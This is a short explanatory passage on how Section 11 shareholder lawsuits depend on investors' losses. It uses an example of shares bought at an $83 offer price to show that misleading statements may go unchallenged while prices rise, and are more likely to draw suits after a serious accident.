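Shareholders can sue over a misleading statement under Section 11 if they lost money on the shares. Someone who bought at the offer price of $83 and sold at $77.90 on 24 November could claim at most $5.10 a share, and someone still holding the shares on 3 December, when they closed at $121.04, had no loss to claim. A misleading statement may therefore bring no lawsuits while investors are making money. Lawsuits are likely to follow a serious accident, when the price has fallen and lawyers review everything the company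 said about safety.
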